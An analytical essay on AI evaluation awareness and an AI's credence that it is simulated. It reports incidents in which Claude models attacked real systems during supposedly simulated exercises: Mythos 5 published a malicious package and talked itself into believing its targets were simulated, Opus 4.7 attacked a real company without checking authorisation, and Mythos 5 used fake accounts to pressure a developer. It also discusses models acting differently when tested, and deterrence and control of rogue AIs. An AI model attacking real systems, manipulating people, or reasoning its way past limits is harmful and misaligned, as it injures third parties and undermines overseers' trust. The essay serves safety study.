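Some of this ability may come from irrelevant clues. In a separate experiment, six models judged transcripts of real coding sessions, and all six rated those written by Claude Opus 4.5 the most realistic. The writer's identity explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, when it should have explained none. Asking a model about tests could also make it more suspicious, and it might not answer honestly. Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on what models would notice without being asked.

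Models can recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models and found that a simple classifier could distinguish tests from real use based on the models' internal activity. But in more than 93.9% of 3,000 samples from each model, the text showed no sign of this awareness.

Other models mention this suspicion far more often. Li and colleagues cite Apollo Research, a safety organisation, which found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about evaluations in up to a third of its runs in tests for scheming. They also cite Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the share of cases where the model voiced suspicion rose from 20% to 80% during training. These figures come from different tests, so we can't use them to measure how much awareness has grown from one model to the next.

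### Changing the belief to see what it does

A model might recognise a test and still behave as it otherwise would. Researchers can check whether recognising the test affects behaviour by steering, which means strengthening or weakening a pattern in the model's internal activity while it runs. If weakening the pattern linked to tests changes the model's behaviour, its belief that it was being tested probably influenced that behaviour.

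Li and colleagues report that Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), Hua and colleagues (2025) and Anthropic all found such changes in behaviour relevant to safety. Their summary doesn't include the size of the changes or any side effects. Steering a model to treat a test as real probably makes its picture of its situation less accurate. This may not matter if developers steer it only for a measurement, but a model trained never to suspect a test could refuse harmless security exercises or be badly confused by an obviously artificial one.

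Developers can also make tests harder to recognise by building them from real conversations. In a method from OpenAI, developers remove the last reply from a conversation and the tested model writes a new one. Li and colleagues replaced up to nine of the last messages, but the transcripts still carried traces of the model that had written the originals. These traces explained between 8.4% and 11.3% of the variation in scores, and that share did not fall steadily as the researchers replaced more messages.

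Under Anthropic's published principles, Claude may suspect that it is being tested but should behave consistently anyway, because it is "prudent to behave as if the consequences may be real". Like influence weighting, this changes the decision without changing the belief.

It is hard to check whether Claude follows this principle. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, in which an investigator used tools that read the model's internal activity and a judge then scored how far awareness of a test had shaped one of the model's choices. The score was six or more out of ten in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether this awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how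 much.

Until developers report this, good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked for deeper investigation of evaluation awareness when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low, but said it was more confident of this because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

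### Real targets in a simulated exercise

In 2026, several Claude models attacked real computer systems during exercises that were supposed to be sealed off from the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) described three incidents found in a review of 141,006 test runs. The models were playing capture-the-flag, in which a model must break into a machine to find hidden information. Anthropic told them in the prompt that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the exercises.

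In that first account, Anthropic said the models had been led to believe, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems they found were simulated. It called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, withdrew much of this explanation. Anthropic said it should have avoided such strong claims about what the models believed when its evidence was what they had written. It also disclosed a fourth incident, from January. What it reported about belief differs from model to model:

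| Model | What it wrote about its targets | Anthropic's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Nearly always that they were simulated | Biased reasoning, and perhaps not an entirely genuine belief |
| Internal research model | Simulated, until it recognised a real company | Biased reasoning, but some concern about real effects |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that was part of the exercise | Reckless, since it hardly ever questioned whether the company was a permitted target |
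| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Not reported | Not yet examined in depth |

Opus 4.7 knew the company was real and assumed it was allowed to attack, so a mistaken belief in a simulation can't explain what it did. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

Anthropic's July post also mentions the incident that prompted its review, in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The post doesn't say whether those models thought Hugging Face was simulated.

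### Did Mythos 5 believe what it wrote?

Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Early in the run, the model wrote that doing this on the real internet would be a real attack and unacceptable. It then decided it was in a simulation, partly because it didn't recognise the certificates securing its connections and partly because the date was in 2026. When real security scanners installed the package, the model took them for scripted parts of the exercise.

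Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the run to a fresh copy of Mythos 5, without the preceding context. The fresh copies judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

This comparison probably exaggerates the bias somewhat. The fresh copies hadn't seen the prompt saying that the environment was a simulation, which was legitimate evidence because it came from the people running the exercise. Realistic details are also weak evidence that an environment is real, because designers of security exercises often include them.

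The way Mythos 5's answers changed during the run is harder to defend. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, it accepted this possibility in about 88% of its answers. By the time it published the package, the figure was close to zero, even though the model had seen much more of the real internet. The figure rose to about 40% when the system later compressed the transcript to save space. This suggests that the model's opinion depended heavily on its own earlier reasoning.

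Anthropic also edited the evidence to test whether the belief affected the model's actions. When signs of a real system were added at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit itself, it wrote that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%. It still acted against outside systems in about 45% of replays, much the same as before. Adding a line that explicitly said the host was on the public internet worked better. The model then never published the package by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

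Tools that read the model's internal activity gave weaker evidence. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 referred to a simulation, they found internal signs that the model might have registered the environment as real. These tools can produce false explanations, and Anthropic treats the result as inconclusive.

After its original target shut down, the internal research model wrote about 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning on whether the internet it had reached was real. The evidence was mixed, since some security certificates were genuine but some replies seemed to arrive too fast. The model labelled 31% of this evidence as pointing to a real system, while a fresh copy put the figure at 66%. The original model concluded that it was in a complete replica of the internet, and it did so again in 75% of replays.

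The model eventually recognised a real company and stopped. In July, Anthropic had taken this as an encouraging sign, but when it replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. The model stopped every time when Anthropic inserted a statement into its reasoning that the environment was real, and never stopped when the inserted statement was that the environment was simulated. Its belief clearly affected its actions, much more than in the experiments with Mythos 5. In both incidents, suspecting a simulation gave the model a reason to carry on, whereas some proposals depend on the same suspicion making an AI more careful.

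### Better behaviour in a simulated replay

Anthropic then built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident and ran Mythos 5 and newer models in it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so the test can't show what they would do if they mistook a real environment for a simulated one.

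In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested. They disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models knew they were being tested.

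Anthropic has some evidence that training can reduce biased reasoning. Adding more alignment exercises to a model's training made such reasoning less common in a separate test, and it had also become less common in Anthropic's released models over time. A model that weighs evidence fairly should be less likely to mistake a real system for a simulated one. However, it could also become better at recognising tests, which would make its good behaviour in them harder to interpret.

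### What a calibrated model would say

To be calibrated about whether it is being tested, a model must account for how common tests are among conversations that look like its own. Suppose a certain clue appears in 80% of tests and 20% of real conversations. If tests and real conversations are equally common, a conversation with the clue has an 80% chance of being a test. If there are 1,000 real conversations for every test, the chance is about 0.4%.

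Neither Li and colleagues nor Anthropic's reports on the incidents give the actual ratio of tests to real conversations. The researchers put together the sample of 413 tests and 333 real conversations in EvalDetectBench, and they warn that it is unlikely to match any company's real traffic. A single overall ratio wouldn't be enough anyway, because a request to break into a fictional company's computers is much more likely to be an exercise than a request for help with a letter is.

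AUROC doesn't measure calibration either. A model that assigned a 0.98 probability of being a test to every test and 0.97 to every real conversation would have a perfect AUROC of 1, despite being nearly certain that each real conversation was a test. In the experiment where six models judged real coding sessions, they classified the sessions as tests about half the time. If models did the same in ordinary use, they would suspect tests far too often, but the wording of the experiment's questions may have encouraged those answers.

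In the incidents, a high initial credence in a simulation was reasonable, because almost every exercise of this type is simulated and the prompt said that this one was. If the chance of reaching a real system were one in 20,000, ten independent signs, each three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, would raise it to about 75%. The signs in these incidents weren't independent, since a designer who copied one realistic detail would probably copy others, so the right figure is uncertain. But a calibrated model should become less sure that it is in a simulation as evidence against that accumulates, and Mythos 5 mostly became more sure.

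Anthropic asked Mythos 5 how likely it was that its target was real, and it answered 5%. By the reasoning behind influence weighting, a model with that estimate should refuse any action whose harm in base reality would be more than 19 times its benefit in the exercise. An attack on real companies seems well above that limit. But when Anthropic asked why it was going ahead, Mythos 5 called the 5% a lazy hedge and lowered it to between 1% and 2%, which raises the limit to between 49 and 99 times. Giving more weight to base reality won't restrain a model that lowers its probability of being there whenever the weighting implies that it should stop.

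## What is lost if most agents really are simulated

Claude Mythos 5 was wrong when it wrote that its targets were simulated, but another AI with the same suspicion could be right. If 999 of the 1,000 AIs with certain observations are simulated, a prior that keeps their credence in being simulated low misleads nearly all of them. In 2015 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, disagreed about whether an AI that is almost sure it is simulated has made a mistake.

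### Is near-certainty a failure of learning?

Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* describes how a simulator could change an AI's beliefs about who is typing its instructions. Commenters argued about this problem below the article. Christiano (2015), in *We can imagine two regimes*, separates a weak form of the problem from a strong one. In the weak form, the AI's beliefs about simulations cause only a few errors, and its operators can limit the total damage by correcting each one directly, for instance by pressing a switch that the AI senses.

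Designers would still have to make sure that a few errors can't cause a catastrophe. Christiano considers this very hard, because the same error could appear in all of the AI's prediction systems at once and persist until a person stepped in. He adds that designers face a similar constraint for many more ordinary reasons.

In the strong form of the problem, the AI is perhaps 99.999% sure that it is simulated and could make tens of thousands of errors. Christiano agrees that this would be dire, but he classifies it as a failure of learning, because after wrongly predicting a hundred times that it is in a simulation, the AI should have learned the general rule that it isn't in one.

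Suppose a simulator would interfere with half of the events the AI predicts. Each ordinary outcome is then twice as likely in base reality as in a simulation, so observing one halves the odds that the AI is simulated. A 99.999% credence in being simulated means odds of 99,999 to one, and 17 ordinary outcomes in a row would bring that credence below one half.

Yudkowsky questions whether the AI's belief that it is simulated is mistaken. The attack works only on an AI that correctly forecasts millions of copies of itself, so he expects distant superintelligences to actually run those copies. Simulating an AI that hasn't yet become superintelligent would take very few of their resources. Bluffing would take even fewer, but an AI with a good enough model of the simulator would detect the bluff. Yudkowsky concludes that a remedy has to work even if a million indistinguishable copies really exist.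 A simulator can get around a remedy that removes only false beliefs by making the belief true.

In the example, the simulator could start another 99,999 copies that remember the same 17 ordinary outcomes. An AI that divides its credence equally among all the AIs with its memories would then return to 99.999% credence that it is simulated.

Christiano objects to the equal division. In a comment that seems to answer Yudkowsky, he calls a uniform prior over observers a critical learning failure, and says that describing the resulting beliefs as true or false assumes too much philosophy. AIXI, the theoretical agent that uses the Solomonoff prior, gives some weight to every predictor instead of dividing its credence equally among observers, and some fairly simple predictors reject the simulation argument.

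Christiano leaves open whether AIXI would be 50% or 99.999% sure that it is simulated. He only expects people to agree that its credence would stay below 99.99...%, with more than twenty nines after the decimal point. This limit roughly follows if a predictor that rejects the simulation argument needs at most about 90 extra bits. Extra copies couldn't push AIXI past this limit, whereas dividing credence equally among copies sets no limit. Christiano also doubts that existing machine-learning techniques would accept the simulation argument with extreme confidence.

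Yudkowsky's objection seems right about any safeguard that works by detecting false beliefs. It is weaker against an AI that learns from its own record which rule predicts well, because such an AI doesn't need to decide whether it is simulated. Convincing simulated copies of the AI would have the same record and learn the same rule. The rule would predict wrongly for the copies once the simulator interfered, but would keep predicting correctly for the AI in base reality.

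### The score for one real AI and 999 simulated ones

The logarithmic loss measures how much accuracy the copies lose. It is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed, so lower is better. Suppose one real AI and 999 simulated ones have identical observations and therefore all state the same credence that they are simulated.

| Credence stated by all 1,000 AIs | Loss of the real AI | Loss of each simulated AI | Average loss |
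|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 4.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.001 | 0.008 |

Lowering the credence from 0.999 to 0.01 cuts the real AI's loss from 6.9 to 0.01 and raises the average loss from 0.008 to 4.60. A credence of zero would reduce the real AI's loss slightly further but make the average loss infinite.

People in base reality who build an AI to advise them should look at the real AI's loss, because the simulated copies' errors don't affect them. The average loss over all 1,000 AIs suits someone who wants an AI's beliefs to be accurate wherever it is running, or an AI that is trying to work out its own position and has no reason to favour one copy over another.

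The designers' choice is harder if they might be simulated themselves. When simulators copy only the AI, as with Matolcsi's oracle, the only team of designers is in base reality. When simulators copy the whole Earth, 1,000 teams make the same decision for the same reasons. If they all choose a prior of 0.01, each team should expect its own AI to have a loss of 4.60. A team that cared only about accuracy would choose 0.999.

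Such a team might still prefer the lower credence because errors in base reality do more harm. If an error there counts W times as much as an error in one simulation, 0.01 gives a lower total loss than 0.999 once W is above about 670. The credence with the lowest total loss is 999 / (999 + W), which reaches 0.01 when W is about 99,000. A designer who knows about the copies and still sets the credence at 0.01 is therefore doing influence weighting, but building the weight into a probability instead of stating it separately. The AI can't adjust that weight for decisions with different stakes.

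These losses are on the question of whether the AI is simulated, which it may never be asked. Its other predictions suffer only where simulations differ from base reality. For example, an event might have a probability of 0.9 in base reality and 0.1 in every simulation. If the AI's credence that it is simulated is 0.01, its expected loss on that prediction is about 0.33 if it is real and 2.01 if it is simulated. If its credence is 0.999, the expected losses are about 2.08 and 0.33. Where simulations copy base reality faithfully, the credence does not affect the AI's other predictions.

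Operators in base reality can correct only the real AI, whether they press a switch, supply accurate data or retrain it. Inside a simulation, the simulator decides what the switch does and which data arrive. It can imitate every correction until the decision it cares about, so that a simulated copy learns to trust an environment that is about to mislead it. Christiano's remedy therefore lowers the real AI's loss but may raise the average loss across the real AI and its copies.

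### Can a prior be wrong?

The calculation assumed a known number of copies. An AI that doesn't know which world exists also needs a prior over worlds, and we can't use the logarithmic loss to rank those priors without the true weights.

In the earlier example, only world B contains simulated AIs. Suppose each world counts once, regardless of how many AIs it contains. An AI that gives B a prior of 0.1 then has a credence of about 0.1 that it is simulated, and one that gives B a prior of 0.5 has a credence of about 0.5. Under the first AI's prior, the expected losses are about 0.33 for itself and 0.69 for the second AI. Under the second AI's prior, they are 1.20 for the first AI and 0.69 for itself. Each AI therefore expects a lower loss than the other, and if both worlds produce the same observations, neither can learn from them which AI has the lower loss.

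In a discussion under his post on the oracle, Matolcsi says it is plausible that each part of the multiverse has an objective degree of reality, which people might one day work out. If so, a prior that gives simulated worlds too little weight is mistaken, even if the AI that holds it never finds out.

A commenter disputed this, arguing that an agent exists in many places at once and that there is no truth about which one it is "really" in. It can only decide how much it cares about what its actions do in each place. Matolcsi asked whether this made the prior something like ethics, which each of us chooses and can later bargain over with beings who chose differently. The commenter agreed, but expected mathematical and logical facts to make some priors much more natural than others, so the choice would be only partly arbitrary. The commenter also admitted that this view doesn't explain why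 our expectations about our own future feel so much like beliefs about facts.

Another participant doubted that any coherent weighting exists once the multiverse is general enough. The lack of one would undermine both probability and expected value. It would therefore also undermine the usual alternative to changing the prior, which relies on expected value.

If the choice of prior is partly a choice of values, designers who give simulated worlds little weight have decided that their AI should care mostly about base reality, which isn't a factual mistake. This makes a low prior on being simulated easier to defend, but the designers could no longer use the common argument that the simulation hypothesis is too complicated to be likely. They would have to say why they care less about complicated worlds. They also could no longer call a simulator with a different prior irrational for thinking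 its own simulations important.

Even in a single world with a known number of copies, philosophers disagree about whether an agent should divide its credence equally among them. Adam Elga's principle requires this whenever an agent knows that others share its subjective state. Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, argues against it on the grounds that such principles usually involve confusing risk with uncertainty. A gambler who knows that a die is fair faces risk, because each face has a definite probability of one sixth. If he has no idea how the die is weighted, he faces uncertainty and needn't act as though each face had that probability.

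Other critics argue that Elga's derivation is circular because one step is justified only if the principle is already true. On a view like Weatherson's, an AI that knows about 999 copies could decline to give a precise credence that it is simulated. There would then be no single loss to put in the table, but people relying on the AI would still need a way to turn its uncertainty into a decision, such as Kosoy and Appel's rule of planning for the worst case.

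### Deterring a rogue AI with copies of itself

A low simulation credence also rules out plans in which humans are the simulators. In 2007 Rolf Nelson proposed deterring a hostile AI with a public promise. Suppose a rogue AI appears in 2040 that wants only to calculate some number to 400 decimal places, and would destroy humanity as a side effect of turning the Earth into computers. Nelson would promise in advance that if a friendly AI appeared instead, he would ask it to run a copy of the rogue AI until it had to decide whether to attack. If the copy attacked, he would switch it off. If it spared humanity, he would let it finish its calculation. The real rogue AI would have read the promise on the internet, and couldn't rule out being the copy.

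Suppose, with invented numbers, that the real AI has a 0.99 chance of finishing its calculation if it attacks and a 0.9 chance if it spares humanity. A simulated copy also has a 0.9 chance if it spares humanity, but no chance if it attacks. If the AI's credence that it is simulated is s, its chance of finishing is 0.99 × (1 − s) if it attacks and 0.9 if it doesn't. The promise therefore deters the AI when s is above 1/11, or about 0.09. Under equal division, a single copy makes s one half, far more than the plan needs. An AI whose prior keeps s at 0.01 would still attack.

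Nelson's 2007 blog post *Things that could go wrong* lists ways an AI could be "deterrence-proof". In one, the AI's makers believe their own world is real and program the AI with an axiom that it isn't simulated. In another, the AI evolves, and the assumption that it isn't simulated becomes fixed because acting on it is useful.

Nelson calls both kinds of AI irrational, because AIs in that situation would achieve more of their goals on average if they accepted that they might be simulated. With one real AI and 999 simulated copies, the average chance of finishing is 0.9 if they all spare humanity and about 0.001 if they all attack. But the real AI does better by attacking, so his verdict depends on averaging over all the agents, as did the argument for a credence of 0.999.

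He thought the plan had only a small chance of working but might be worth trying, given what was at stake. The 2004 Elga paper that Weatherson criticises had already described a human version. Dr Evil, safe in his fortress, learns that his enemies have made a duplicate of him and will torture the duplicate unless he surrenders. Elga concludes that Dr Evil should surrender, though he isn't entirely comfortable with the conclusion. Nelson suspected that Elga wouldn't surrender in Dr Evil's place.

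In 2014 Bostrom described anthropic capture more generally as a way for people to control a powerful AI. A prior that protects an AI from hostile simulators would also stop people from controlling it this way.

### Why the threat might fail anyway

How much designers give up depends on whether the threat would have worked. Michael Vassar, commenting on *Things that could go wrong*, pointed out that the AI might know of another kind of simulation that was more likely than Nelson's and rewarded different behaviour. Nelson accepted this in his updated list, *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012), and added that the AI's behaviour would then be hard to predict or influence.

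The later list also includes problems with the people making the promise. They might lose interest once they were safe, or keep the promise in some token way that no AI would find convincing. They might decide that it was unethical to create hostile minds to threaten them. Even if they carried out the plan honestly, the AI might lose more by changing its behaviour than they were willing to give it in return.

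The AI's goal matters too. A simulated copy can finish calculating a number, because the calculation gives the same digits inside a simulation. An AI that wants physical paperclips may not care about simulated ones. If so, it would reason that it should attack if it is real, and that nothing it does matters if it is simulated.

In online discussions of the plan, critics objected that a rogue AI could change its own code, before reading anything about the outside world, so that it never responded to such threats. Anyone who later simulated it would find that the threat had no effect and would have no reason to carry it out.

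This works only if the simulators stop running copies they can't influence. If they keep running immune copies and switch those off too, an immune AI has a 0.99 × (1 − s) chance of finishing, the same as any AI that attacks, and immunity is the better choice only when s is below 1/11. One participant concluded that nobody should build an AI that doesn't believe the simulation argument. But the simulators can't prove in advance that they would keep running copies they couldn't influence, so the AI has to guess which side would give way.

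Others recast the plan as a trade. The rogue AI spares humanity in the histories where it wins, and the friendly AI finishes the rogue AI's calculation in the histories where humanity wins. A low credence in being simulated wouldn't prevent this trade, because the rogue AI doesn't have to doubt that it is real. But it must care about what happens in other histories and trust the friendly AI to do its part.

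An AI also needs much less doubt to meet a small demand than it does in Nelson's example. In a debate about whether a superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would leave a gap for the Earth's sunlight, one participant estimated that the gap would take up about 4.5 × 10^(−10) of the structure. If the AI valued a simulator's reward as much as the whole structure, it would have a reason to leave the gap even if its credence that it was simulated were only slightly above that fraction. This protection would survive if designers lowered the prior to one in a million, but not if they set it to zero. At one in a million, however, hostile simulators could also get the AI to grant them equally small favours.

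### Giving an AI the belief on purpose

Some writers want AIs to assign a higher probability to being simulated. *Message to Any Future AI* builds on Nelson's plan and addresses the AI directly. It argues that the AI is probably in a simulation that tests its benevolence towards humans. It also argues that the number of nested simulations is unknown, so an AI that discovered and escaped one simulation would have reason to suspect that it was still in another.

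Habdank (2026), in *A testable framework for AI alignment*, proposes training AIs to believe they are simulated, as part of a complete worldview called Simulation Theology. The AI would believe that an all-seeing optimiser in base reality runs our universe to train a model of human intelligence, and that each human life supplies some of the training data. Killing people or forcing them all into similar lives would ruin the data. The optimiser might then intervene or shut the simulation down, which would end the AI as well. The AI couldn't take humanity's place, because the optimiser has no use for an AI's experience. The AI also wouldn't know exactly what the optimiser wants, and Habdank expects this to discourage it from trying to exploit the rules.

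The proposal is modelled on the idea that religious belief can restrain people with psychopathic traits even when nobody is watching them. Habdank's evidence for this is weak. Habdank claims that believers with such traits behave much better than non-believers, but cites an experiment on how reminders of God affect behaviour in an anonymous economic game.

Habdank says that the proposal doesn't depend on whether the simulation hypothesis is true, only on whether AIs that hold the belief deceive people less. Habdank suggests first fine-tuning existing models on scenarios built around the belief, then looking for it in the models' internal activity. Later tests would add the belief to the principles that guide a model and to a model's original training. Habdank reports no results from any of these tests.

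Habdank acknowledges in the preprint that an AI might only pretend to believe the worldview. A superintelligent AI might also reject it after finding a simpler one, or look for loopholes in how the optimiser intervenes. The AI has to accept a very specific claim about what the simulators want, and merely suspecting that it is simulated may have the opposite effect to the one Habdank intends, as may have happened with Mythos 5.

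With both Simulation Theology and a zero prior, designers choose a belief for its effect on behaviour, and a capable AI may notice that the evidence doesn't support it. An AI whose zero prior fails will hold whatever credence its evidence supports, but if Simulation Theology half succeeds, the AI will be convinced that somebody outside the world is judging it, and could be manipulated by anyone who persuades it that they know what the judge wants.

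### Cooperation between agents that may be simulated

Doubting that it is real can also benefit an AI that nobody is threatening. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting is better for each agent whatever the other does, so two self-interested agents end up with 1 each when they could have had 3.

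The agents could have a device that simulates the two of them playing the game and shows them the result before they choose. This doesn't help if the simulated agents have no such device, because agents who have watched a simulation then know that they are real and that their choice can no longer affect what the other does.

Kovarik and colleagues therefore let the simulated agents use the device too, as well as the agents they simulate, and so on. Each time, the device fails to run the simulation with a probability of, say, 1%, so the chain eventually ends. The innermost pair acts first, without having seen anything. Each pair further out watches all the simulations further in and then acts. Only the choices of the outermost, real pair count towards the payoffs.

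An agent in this game can't tell whether it is real or whether another pair is watching it. Suppose both agents cooperate unless they have seen somebody defect. At a 1% refusal rate, an agent that has seen only cooperation has a 1% chance of being real. Defecting gets it 5 if it is real, but in the other 99% of cases the pairs further out see the defection and defect too, so the real agents get 1 each. The expected payoff from defecting is 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.04, compared with 3 for cooperating.

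If the agents' prior keeps their credence that they are simulated at 0.01, the same sum gives 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.96 for defecting. Both agents therefore defect, and each agent in the real pair gets 1. With these payoffs, an agent's credence that it is simulated must be at least one half for cooperating to be worthwhile.

Kovarik and colleagues prove that the game is strategically equivalent to playing the original game repeatedly, with the innermost simulation as the first round. Results about repeated games therefore carry over, including the unwelcome result that one agent could extort the other. It could do this with the same kind of rule, for example by defecting whenever the number of simulations below is divisible by ten and punishing any objection.

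Agents that can read each other's code have other ways to cooperate. An agent can adopt a rule of cooperating only with exact copies of its own program. This works even if the agent is certain it is real, but it fails if the two programs differ at all. Alternatively, each agent can simulate the other and do what it does, with a small chance of cooperating without simulating so that the simulations eventually end. Kovarik and colleagues show that joint simulation can support a wider range of cooperative outcomes than this second method.

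They also distinguish their agents' doubt from the question of whether humans are simulated. An agent in the game knows how its world works, including that the device exists and how often it refuses, and is unsure only of its own place in the chain. A designer could try to preserve this doubt while excluding distant simulators, by letting the AI believe it might be simulated only by machines it has independent evidence of. A zero prior on being simulated rules out these simulations too, so the AI would defect even while watching the device simulate it.
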